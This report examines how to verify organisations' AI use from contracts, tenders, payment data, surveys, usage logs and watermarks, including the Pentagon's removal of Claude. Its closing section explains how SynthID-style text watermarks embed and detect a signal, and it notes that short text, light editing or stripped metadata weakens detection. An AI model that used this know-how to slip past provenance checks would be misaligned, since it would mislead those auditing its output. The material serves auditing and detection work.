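Contract databases name the prime contractor, the company that the government pays. If that company is a reseller, the database may not name the AI's maker. The software may also belong to a subcontractor. For example, a subcontractor of one service provider for New York's Office of Children and Family Services uses AI to monitor caseworkers. The state could publish every contract it signed with its service providers without revealing this.

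Grants create a similar gap. New York's criminal justice agency gives counties money for police technology, including AI-powered license plate readers, but told New York Focus that it doesn't track recipients' use of AI. The state therefore records a grant to a county, and the purchase appears in the county's records.

Contract descriptions may omit AI even when it influences who wins. Timm cites a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration contract that went to a company that charged a 15% premium and planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date. The agency defended the premium partly by saying that AI was one of its goals, but the losing bidder complained that the evaluation criteria did not mention AI. The plan to use Gemini became public because a competitor challenged the award, and a researcher might never have learned about it from the contract's description.

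Government staff can sometimes acquire free or cheap AI tools without going through the usual purchasing checks. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities and found that purchases below certain cost thresholds skip these checks. They also read the cities' procurement handbooks to confirm the thresholds. They recruited through personal contacts and mostly reached large cities, so we can't tell from the interviews how common such acquisitions are. An unpaid pilot may leave an agreement or an email, but it involves no payment that a spending database would record.

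Tools that an agency builds itself are also hard to match to contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs built VA GPT, so no vendor sells a product by that name. A researcher would have to find out which model it runs on, then search the department's contracts for that model or the cloud service that hosts it.

Secrecy leaves gaps in both the inventory and the procurement records. The federal inventory exempts the agencies whose AI use is perhaps of most public interest, and public databases omit classified contracts. If a researcher finds neither an inventory entry nor a contract for a military system, the two records match, but this is no evidence that the system doesn't exist.

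### Tenders from a government without an inventory

China's military publishes no AI inventory, but its units advertise some of their purchases through tenders, which invite companies to bid. Researchers use these to find out what the units want. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analyzed thousands of Chinese military purchasing records. It could identify 97 individual AI chips, and US companies, including Nvidia, had designed nearly all of them.

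Reuters used the same kind of evidence after the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips in 2022. For *China's military and government acquire Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024), its reporters reviewed more than 100 tenders in which state bodies had obtained the A100, one of the restricted chips. Military tenders were often so heavily redacted that the reporters couldn't learn who had won them or why the military wanted the chips.

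Tenders can also name AI models. For *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters examined hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. It found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of open-weight models, and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built.

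These tenders are useful partly because a military unit can download DeepSeek's models without a contract, so a request for servers or software that mentions them may be the only public record. But a tender shows only that the unit intended to buy something. The unit could cancel the purchase, the winning bidder could deliver a system with another model, or the system could go unused.

Award notices are somewhat stronger evidence because they show the buyer chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), also from CSET, uses 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. This larger sample is better for studying who supplies the military, but an award doesn't prove delivery or use.

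All these studies depend on what the military chose to publish. Secret purchases are missing, and a search for "DeepSeek" finds only tenders that name it. Twelve tenders mention DeepSeek and one mentions Qwen, but these counts don't measure how much the military uses each.

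## Do payment records and surveys agree on business use of AI?

Private companies seldom publish their contracts, but the banks and card companies that handle their payments can see which AI suppliers they pay. Ramp, a US company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, uses such records to compile the monthly Ramp AI Index. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), 50.4% of businesses paid for AI in March 2026, while the US government's estimate of business use, from a Census Bureau survey, was 18.9%.

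### How Ramp and the Census Bureau count

| | Ramp AI Index | Census Bureau survey |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | Ramp's customers, over 50,000 in spring 2026 | A sample of 1.2 million US employers outside farming |
| Evidence | Card, invoice and bank-transfer payments | Answers to a question |
| What counts | Any payment for an AI product or service | Use of AI in any business function |
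| Period | One month | The previous two weeks |
| Free tools | Left out | Included, if the respondent thinks of them |

Ramp's software identifies AI purchases from the seller's name and the line items on receipts and bills. Ramp (2026) puts the current sample at more than 85,000 businesses. A business counts as an adopter in any month when it makes at least one AI payment, so a company with 500 employees counts the same whether one of them has a subscription or all of them do. Read literally, this definition would count a business that pays once a year only in the month it pays.

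The Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business gets it once every 12 weeks for a year. About 10% responded during the winter of 2025–26, according to a summary of Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. In March 2026, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in any of its business functions" in the last two weeks. It gave machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition as examples, so its definition of AI is broader than one based on a list of companies that sell chatbots.

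The gap between Ramp's rate and the Census rate has hardly changed since March. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) gives Ramp's rate for October as 56.8%. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives the Census rate for the two weeks ending November 1 as 25.0%. Both rates rose by about six points, although Ramp also changed its method and added customers over that period.

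The Census Bureau has also changed its question. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since October 19, explaining that this used to be called AI. The new term had no obvious effect on the reported rate of use, which was 24.6% in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2% and 25.0% with the new wording.

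### Explaining the gap

The gap between the two rates has four parts:

gap = customer mix + payment without use + use that the survey misses − use without payment

The last part is subtracted because a business that uses only free tools can count as a user in the survey but not in Ramp's data. If both sources covered the same businesses and everyone answered accurately, the Census rate might well be higher. Measuring all four parts would require matching individual businesses' payments with their survey answers, which no published study appears to have done. Published figures do put limits on the size of some parts.

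Ramp's customers are not typical US businesses. In its first account of the index, Ramp (2025) called it "a fair criticism" that they are more likely to adopt AI. But their size explains little of the gap. In September 2026, Ramp's rate was 55.9% overall and 50.0% for businesses with fewer than 25 employees. Adjusting the overall rate to match the sizes of US businesses would lower it by slightly less than that 5.9-point difference, because some US businesses have 25 or more employees.

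Differences between industries don't explain the gap either, because Ramp's rate is higher within each industry. The table compares Ramp's March figures with Census figures for the period ending May 3. The Census figures come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), except the one for health care, which comes from Kent Applied.

| Industry | Ramp | Census Bureau |
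|---|---|---|
| Information and technology | 77% | 39.7% |
| Finance | 68% | 33.9% |
| Retail | 44% | about 14% |
| Health care | 36% | 20.2% |

The lowest rate that Ramp published for any industry in March was 28%, for accommodation and food services. This was still above the national Census rate of 18.9%, so no reweighting of Ramp's published industries could bring its figure down to the Census rate. The two sources also rank some industries differently. Retail is ahead of health care in Ramp's data but behind it in the Census Bureau's.

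Ramp's customers also differ from other businesses of the same size and industry. A restaurant that manages its spending through Ramp is probably more interested in software than one that doesn't. Another set of payment records suggests that this difference matters a great deal. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) followed payments by 4.6 million small firms that bank with Chase. Between 2019 and December 2025, 26.1% of those with employees paid for AI at least once. In December 2025 alone, 46.6% of Ramp's customers paid for it, according to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*.

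A count of everyone who has ever paid should be higher than a count for one month, so the real difference between the two groups of customers may be larger. But Chase can't see what its customers buy through other banks, and its sample contains only small firms. Even so, Chase's figure was closer to the Census rate for December, about 18%, than to Ramp's.

Economists who sell neither dataset have found that survey results also depend on which businesses are sampled. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compared the Census survey with a survey of business executives. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI, while in the executive survey, firms using AI employed 78% of workers. Allen attributed most of the difference to which firms each survey covered and whether it counted firms or employees, but didn't include Ramp in the comparison.

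John Haltiwanger, an economist who advises the Census team, reached a similar conclusion in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). He and his colleagues found rates of 50–70% in the Census data for larger firms in industries that use AI heavily, which is close to the rates from the executive surveys. Ramp's overall rate would therefore not be surprising for a group of large software companies and banks. Its 50% rate for small businesses is harder to explain, because the Census rates for firms with fewer than 20 employees were 21–23% in the autumn.

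### Use that the survey misses

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI "in producing goods or services". Ramp had argued for nearly a year that this was too narrow, since many companies use AI in sales, accounting or customer service. The bureau's own interviews supported the criticism, as some respondents first answered no and then described using AI in hiring or project management. After the bureau broadened the question, the measured rate of AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026).

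The 18.9% already includes that correction, so the old wording can't explain the gap in March. But the current question may still miss some use. In Europe, statistical offices ask firms about eight specific AI technologies and find about five times as many users as when they count only AI used in production. The economists writing for the St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to the old US figures and estimated that 34% of US firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025 and 45.4% in October.

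The second prediction is close to Ramp's rate at the time, but it only weakly supports that rate. The prediction assumes that American firms follow the European pattern, and even in early 2025 only two European countries had more AI use in production than the United States. The prediction for October therefore relies on a US rate near or above the top of the European range.

In late 2025, 10–11% of survey respondents answered "do not know" when asked whether their business used AI, according to Allen. Counting all of their businesses as users would raise the March rate to about 30%, still 20 points below Ramp's. The true rate could also be higher or lower than the survey's estimate because some businesses didn't respond.

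The Census Bureau also asked separately about workers' use of AI. Bonney and colleagues found that between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, while 23% had workers who used it for tasks such as writing. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers using AI but reported no use in a business function. A European-style list might identify some of the same firms, so adding the estimates together could count them twice.

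### Payment without use, and use without payment

Nobody has measured how many businesses pay for AI that they don't use. Some subscriptions must go unused, and many AI purchases are small. The median AI-paying business on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee in September. A ten-person company spending at that rate would pay $157 a month, which might buy subscriptions for a few employees. The person who fills in the Census form might not know about those subscriptions, or might not count them as the business using AI.

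Many businesses appear to use AI without paying for it. Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) reports that 16% of its small-business customers paid for AI with a Chase business credit card in July. In a survey the same month, 83% of about 700 small-business owners said they used AI. In Ramp's comparison with the Census Bureau, however, the payment rate is higher than the survey rate.

The figures differ partly because Chase's survey question counted AI features inside other software. The survey also included owners who don't bank with Chase, and the payment figure leaves out purchases that don't appear in the payment records. The comparison shows that payment records can miss most of what business owners mean by using AI, but not how many owners answered incorrectly.

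Customer mix is probably the largest of the four parts of the gap, given how much lower the rates are among Chase's customers. The published figures are not good enough to quantify its share.

### Workers' answers and usage logs

Workers report more AI use than their employers do. In November 2025, about 41% of US workers said in a household survey that they used generative AI for their jobs. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also relies on a national survey of workers.

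Weighting firms by their number of employees removes much of the difference. According to Bonney and colleagues, firms that told the Census Bureau that some of their workers used generative AI employed 41% of the workforce. The share of workers who report using AI is also 41%, but both figures can be right only if every employee of those firms uses it. If only 60% did, firms with AI-using workers would need to employ about 68% of the workforce. Either some firms don't report their workers' use, or some workers overstate it. The two surveys also don't cover exactly the same workers.

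Logs could help decide between these explanations, but none of these surveys compares a worker's answers with a record of that worker's requests. The Chase figures are a rough substitute because they compare groups of businesses, not individuals. An employer could run a better test by asking its programmers how often they used Copilot last month and comparing their answers with each user's entries in GitHub's AI usage report, which it can already get. This would show how accurately those programmers remember their Copilot use, but would leave out any use through personal accounts.

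### What the payments show about suppliers

In September 2026, 43.8% of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. These shares add up to 84.4%, but only 55.9% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.5% must have paid both companies, more than half of those that paid for AI. An auditor who finds a payment to OpenAI therefore can't rule out a contract with Anthropic.

The ranking of suppliers has depended on Ramp's method. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported from Ramp's data that Anthropic had taken the lead in April, with 34.4% to OpenAI's 32.3%. Ramp then changed its method to capture more spending by large companies. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gives the shares for May and the change from April. Subtracting that change gives April shares of 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic, which would put OpenAI ahead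 in April.

Late payments change the figures too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the median business in the top 1% by AI spending spent $7,205 per employee in August, 9.7% less than in July. Ramp warned that the estimate could change as more transactions arrived, and its current figure for August is $8,568. That is higher than the original July figure, so spending may not have fallen.

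Ramp has also tried to estimate the use of Chinese and other open-weight models by counting payments to platforms that serve many companies' models (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, July 2026). In June, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of the businesses that did, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic, so they were apparently not replacing American models altogether.

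Ramp calls payments to these platforms an "imperfect proxy" for use of open-weight models. The platforms also sell closed models, and a payment doesn't identify the model used, so Ramp concludes that actual use of open-weight models is probably lower. It could also be higher, because a company that downloads DeepSeek and runs it on its own machines pays no platform, and a company that used Cursor's Composer 2 was using a Chinese base model while paying an American supplier. Direct payments to DeepSeek, which only 0.3% of Ramp's businesses made in September, are an even less complete measure.

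Google's share is likely too low for a different reason. In December 2025, Ramp found that 4.3% of businesses paid for Google's AI, but warned that it was probably missing many that used Gemini at no extra charge through Google's office software, Workspace.

Token spending data miss people who use Gemini inside a Workspace document, because they aren't buying tokens. Google received 1.9% of token spending in the week ending October 23, 2026, but that figure covers only customers who connected their AI accounts to a Ramp product for managing token costs. Ramp may also somewhat understate Anthropic's share of businesses, because it can recognize Claude bought through Amazon only if the line items show it.

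### Ramp's commercial interest

Ramp earns money by helping companies control their spending, and now sells a product for controlling spending on AI tokens. The report with the 50.4% figure describes AI as the "most under-managed spend category" and warns of a "blind spot for finance teams". High and fast-growing AI spending gives companies a reason to buy Ramp's product.

The payments are real despite this interest, and Ramp acknowledges that its customers are unusual and that its data miss free tools. But outsiders can't inspect the private transactions or check how Ramp's software classified them. Ramp also often presents the result as a share of "U.S. businesses" when it is a share of businesses on Ramp. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) repeated this shorthand, citing the index for the statement that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI,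 although its charts label the data as coming from Ramp businesses.

### What the totals say about one firm

Suppose a retailer with 40 employees tells a client that it doesn't use AI. Ramp's September rate for retail was 49.9%, and the Census rate in May was about 14%. An auditor who treated these rates as the odds that the retailer uses AI would get very different answers, and neither rate is evidence about this particular retailer. The rates are more useful for deciding whom to check first, since both sources find far more use among software companies and banks than among retailers.

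The retailer's own payments would be much better evidence than the published averages. A card payment to Anthropic would show that the retailer had bought something from an AI company, but not which model it used. If the retailer uses Ramp's token product, Ramp also has its costs by supplier and model, imported from the accounts the retailer connects. An auditor could ask for those records with the retailer's permission.

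Even firms correctly labeled as AI adopters can differ widely in how much AI they use. Kharazian, Ramp's economist, found that the median AI-paying business spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the median business in the top 1% spent about $10,200. Ramp's adoption rate counts each as one business.

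## Can records prove that a model is not being used?

If a retailer says it doesn't use AI, a payment to Anthropic in its financial records would contradict that claim. Finding no such payment wouldn't prove the claim, because staff could be using a model inside the retailer's accounting software or through their personal accounts. The absence of an invoice is evidence that a model isn't being used only to the extent that using it would have produced one.

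### How much an empty search proves

Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under two explanations. When an auditor searches an organization's records for a model and finds nothing:

likelihood ratio = P(finding nothing | model not used) / P(finding nothing | model used)

A ratio of 1 means the search provided no evidence either way, and a larger ratio supports the organization's claim more strongly. The auditor multiplies the odds that the claim was true before the search by this ratio to get the odds after it.

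Suppose the city's parks department says it doesn't use Cedar. The auditor estimates how a department that did use Cedar would probably get it, and how often the search would find each kind of use. All the percentages here are invented.

| Route to Cedar | Chance that a user takes this route | Chance that the search finds it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid service that hosts Cedar | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
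| Other software with Cedar built in | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Machines the city owns or rents | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Employees' own accounts | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

If the department uses Cedar, the search has a 60% chance of finding it and a 40% chance of finding nothing. If the department doesn't use Cedar, the search has a 99% chance of finding nothing, and the other 1% allows for oddities such as a subscription that nobody has opened. Finding nothing is therefore about 2.5 times as likely if the department doesn't use Cedar as if it does (a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.40). If the search found nothing, an auditor who began with even odds would think it about 71% likely that the department was telling the truth. An auditor who began 80% sure that the department used Cedar would still think that it probably did.

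Finding a record would be much more informative. The ratio in favor of use would be 0.60 / 0.01, or 60, and the auditor who began with even odds would be 98% sure that the model was being used.

The auditor can also use the table to decide where to look next. A perfect search of paid services would raise the ratio only from 2.5 to about 2.6. If the auditor asked software vendors which models they use, and so found 80% of built-in use instead of 20%, the ratio would rise to about 4. But as long as the auditor can't search employees' own accounts, the ratio can't exceed about 10, even if the search of everything else is perfect.

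An auditor can make a stronger case with records showing that use was impossible. If the seller disabled the department's access keys on June 1, nobody could have used those keys on June 2. A June bill of zero is weaker evidence, because the department might have been using capacity it paid for in May. But disabled keys only rule out use through those keys, and the department might have had another way to access the model.

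### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

The Pentagon says it has stopped using Claude, but this is hard to check, partly because Claude reached the military through other companies. Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a Spanish account of BBC reporting, traces the arrangement to November 2024, when Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that they would bring Claude to intelligence and defense agencies. By March 2026, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military was using Claude in the war on Iran, mainly to sift through intelligence reports.

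The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products.

The deadline then moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27. A March 6 memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 2. A nearly identical April 2 memo restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to September 29.

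Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and courts ruled differently on the two designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, along with the order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

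Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court probably would rehear it. Both cases are about whether the ban was lawful, so neither ruling establishes whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude.

### Conflicting statements about when use ended

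On September 10, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he was talking about classified systems. Michael said that work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence platform, had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September.

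The BBC's sources, mostly anonymous former defense officials and contractors who had worked on the Pentagon's AI projects, gave a different account. They said the military used Claude until late September for research, analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. Genbeta's summary places Claude inside Maven more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, which would be around the start of October.

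An unnamed Pentagon official said on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, then said on CBS that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations.

Some of these statements are compatible. If 90% of the work had moved by September 10, the military could still have been using Claude for the other 10% in late September. The April memo also accounts for most of the delay that Genbeta says nobody has explained. The removal took more than a month longer than Hegseth allowed, but the official's announcement came only six days after the September 29 deadline.

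The accounts of Maven are much harder to reconcile. Palantir might have moved most of Maven's users to other models and left Claude available to a few, in which case Michael was exaggerating slightly. The BBC's sources, some of whom had left the government, may instead have had outdated information. Michael had a deadline to defend, and Palantir would have been breaking the Pentagon's rules if it had kept Claude in Maven without an exemption. Both had reason to say the work had moved even if some of it had not, so their statements are weaker evidence than usage records would be. Still, Sankar is in a good position to know, and none of the BBC's sources seems to have described use after October 5.

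Michael also doesn't specify what his 90% measures. Suppose the military had used Claude in 100 classified systems and had moved 90 of them off Claude. If the other ten accounted for half of all tokens, the figure would be 90% by number of systems but 50% by tokens.

### Records that could settle the dispute

| Disputed point | Most useful records | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Maven's work had moved months before September | Requests by model and day, dates of changes to Maven's settings | Palantir |
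| Whether 90% of classified work had moved | A list of systems that had used Claude, with usage by model before and after | Pentagon, Palantir, cloud companies |
| Whether use continued until late September | Cloud billing by model, date of the last request | Amazon, Palantir |
| Whether use had ended by October 5 | Dates on which access credentials stopped working, contract changes removing Claude | Pentagon, Palantir, Amazon |
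| Whether any unit may still use Claude | Exemptions granted by the chief information officer | Pentagon |

None of these records appears to be public. The last row matters because, under the March memo, Davies alone could grant exemptions for critical national security work with no viable alternative. A unit with an exemption could have kept using Claude lawfully after the deadline, though the official's statement of October 5 seems to rule that out.

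Anthropic's own records might not help much. In an April court filing, the company argued that it had no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon had deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). If so, Anthropic doesn't have the request logs it would have for an ordinary API customer. It may know what Palantir and Amazon paid it, but the payments wouldn't show when the military sent its last request.

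For Maven, the most convincing evidence would be a Palantir log showing the last request to Claude, a credential that stopped working the same day, and an Amazon bill with no charges for Claude afterward. An inspector with the right clearance could compare the three without publishing them. This would cover only Maven, so the inspector would also need a list of the other classified systems that had used Claude.

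### The official who pays for Claude at home

At the conference where Michael spoke, another US official, who isn't named, told Vincent about paying for Claude and using it on a computer at home. The official had access to GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified AI tools, but said that 20 minutes with Claude was enough to do work that would take four hours on government systems.

The remark doesn't contradict the Pentagon's statements. Michael was discussing classified systems, and the official didn't say whether the work at home was for the government. If it was, no Pentagon contract, invoice or credential would show it. The evidence would be on the official's card statement and in an Anthropic account that looks like any other private customer's. Even complete Pentagon records would therefore support only the claim that the department's systems don't use Claude, not the claim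 that its staff don't use it for their work.

### What contractors have to certify

The ban also covers contractors. Hegseth first said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, but the Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defense contracts. Anthropic's chief executive read the formal letter the same way in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

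An invoice is also weak evidence of a violation. An engineering company may pay Anthropic every month to use its models on civilian projects without breaking any rule. To find a violation, an auditor would have to know which project each request was for, and the company may use one account for all its projects.

*Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that contractors had to certify full compliance by the deadline. The Air Force Research Laboratory asked its contractors to find all use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report it by August 1 and remove it by September 1. They reported through a web form, according to Breaking Defense, which notes that a company may not know which of its applications rely on Anthropic because software companies often subcontract to each other.

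Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer whom Alper quotes, thought most vendors would find it "really hard" to certify that they had removed Anthropic from their whole supply chain. One of his examples was open-source code that Anthropic had written. Such code could be in a contractor's software without ever sending a request to Claude. The contractor might then have to report an Anthropic product even though it had never used the model and a search of its bills would find nothing.

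The 2018 law behind the surviving designation has its own reporting rules. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained in March that if the government issued a formal order against Anthropic under that law, contractors would have three business days to report any banned product they had supplied or used in their contract work, then ten business days to report how they were correcting the problem. The duty would extend to subcontractors at every level. But a contractor would file no report if it searched carefully and found nothing, or if it never searched at all. An auditor should therefore ask how a contractor searched before giving its certificate much weight.

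The appeals court accepted that such searches are expensive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over "a granular inquiry" into every use of Claude by the Pentagon's main contractors. This is a reasonable argument for banning a product without first studying each use, but it doesn't make the ban easier to verify, because a contractor that wants to certify honestly has to do much the same inquiry itself.

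### A ban on Chinese open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that they consider the models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They cite Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor among the companies using such models.

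A contractor that complies with this ban could have at least as much trouble proving it as the Pentagon's suppliers had with Claude. Anthropic controls who can buy Claude and can close an account, but nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded, and a company running it on its own machines receives no bill for it.

Finding no invoice from a Chinese developer would be nearly worthless as evidence that a contractor doesn't use a Chinese model. Only 0.3% of Ramp's customers paid DeepSeek directly in September. Suppose that one in ten contractors using a Chinese model would have an invoice from its developer, which is probably an overestimate. A search for invoices would find nothing for the other 90%. The likelihood ratio would be about 1 / 0.9, or 1.1, so an auditor who started out 50% confident that a contractor doesn't use a Chinese model would end up about 53% confident.

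Bills from American hosting platforms would be more useful if they listed charges by model. An auditor could also compare the hashes of model files on a contractor's servers with those of Chinese models, though only exact copies would match. Both methods would miss a Chinese base model inside an American product such as Cursor's Composer 2.

The Cursor employee estimated that only about a quarter of the computation used to train Composer 2 went into the base model. A contractor also can't certify that it uses no Chinese models unless the rule says whether a model like this counts as Chinese.

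A statement of what a contractor does use would be easier to test. The government could require contractors to list every model they use on federal work, including the base model of any fine-tuned model. An auditor could then compare the total usage recorded for the listed models with the number of requests made by the contractor's own software. If the listed models accounted for 98% of the requests, unlisted models could have handled at most 2%. The auditor would still have to look for software left out of this count, and would depend on suppliers to name their base models correctly.

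### Companies that claim to use AI and don't

Some companies have made the opposite claim, telling investors that AI does work that people actually do. In these cases, missing records are much stronger evidence that a model is not being used. The company says which product contains the AI, so an auditor knows where the records should be, and the company has a strong incentive to produce them.

Suppose a company says that its AI handles 10,000 orders a day, but it can't show any usage records, bills for AI services or records of its own chips. The chance of finding none of these might be 2% if the company were using the AI and almost 100% if it weren't. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 50, compared with 2.5 for the parks department. Payroll records could strengthen the case by showing who was handling the orders instead.

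In April 2025, prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases on shopping websites without human help. According to the indictment, the app's automation rate was effectively zero, and hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center were completing the purchases by hand. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, also sued him.

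The most important record in the prosecutors' account is Nate's internal measure of how many purchases it had automated. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to this measure and told employees to keep it secret. They also say that Nate had acquired some AI technology and hired data scientists, so an auditor who looked only for spending on AI would have found it and might have believed the company. These are allegations in an indictment, not a court's findings.

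The SEC has settled similar cases. In March 2024, the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 over claims that it used machine learning to analyze its clients' data. According to the SEC, Delphia had admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had not used the data this way, but kept making the claims. In January 2025, the agency settled with Presto Automation, which sold a voice assistant for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said that the product eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that most orders needed human help. Bills for speech recognition would have shown that Presto was using AI, but an auditor would have needed a log of how often people stepped in to test the claim about human order-takers.

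## How do watermarks compare with records as evidence?

A watermark is evidence about a piece of output rather than about a customer. If one of the housing office's letters carries Birch's watermark, Birch probably wrote or rewrote some of the text. But the office, a translation agency or an employee with a private account could have used the model. An invoice for Birch shows that the office bought access to the model, but not which letters the model wrote.

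Developers and regulators don't want watermarks to identify who created the content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that nothing in the mark can identify a user, an organization or a conversation. According to guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the EU's marking rules concern how content was produced, not who created it, and companies shouldn't process information about the creator to mark it.

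### How a text watermark works

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When a model has written "The weather today was cold and", several next words would do equally well, and the software normally uses a random number to pick one. SynthID-Text makes the choice depend on a secret key instead. A simplified version works like this:

1. The model calculates a probability for each possible next token.
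2. The software draws two candidates according to these probabilities, such as "overcast" and "grey".
3. It combines the key, the last few tokens and each candidate to calculate a score of 0 or 1 for that candidate. Without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
4. The candidate with the higher score goes into the text. If the scores are equal, the software picks one at random.
5. To check a text later, a detector with the same key recalculates the score of every token and takes the average.

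The full method draws more candidate words and runs several rounds, like a knockout tournament, with new scores in each. Because the scores depend on the preceding words, "overcast" wins in some sentences and "grey" in others, so readers don't notice a pattern.

Unmarked text has an average score of about 0.5. In marked text, the average depends on how much choice the model had:

expected score = 0.5 + 0.25 × probability that the two candidates differ

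If two words are equally likely, the two candidates differ half the time and the expected score is 0.625. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model gives "Mathematica" a probability close to 1, so the candidates are nearly always the same and the expected score stays close to 0.5. Anthropic therefore expects a weaker mark in factual passages and code. Text that Claude has only lightly proofread may also contain too few of its own words for the mark to be detected.

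Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts, just as a biased coin is harder to detect from a few tosses. Suppose every token is an even choice between two words, and the detector's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts. The simplified version would then detect about 89% of marked texts that are 200 tokens long, but only about a quarter of those that are 50 tokens long.

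A positive watermark result doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Anthropic's detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, and a translation by Claude is fully marked because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that even proofreading or formatting a human text may trigger detection.

The housing office says that it uses AI only to translate letters, but staff also asked a model to score housing applications out of ten. The translations would carry a watermark, but the scores are far too short to hold one. An auditor with only a watermark detector would therefore find evidence that fits the office's statement, while an auditor with the request log would see the scoring requests.

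### Signed metadata and style detectors

Provenance metadata is a signed note attached to a file. Many companies use an open standard called C2PA, which camera makers also use to record where a picture came from. Anyone with suitable software can read the note, and the signature shows whether anyone has changed it.

This metadata can be more specific than a watermark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages companies to include the AI system's name, the provider and the time, and allows them to add the model's version. But Claude's metadata shows only that Claude made or processed the file. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove the metadata. Plain text copied from a chat window can't carry metadata.

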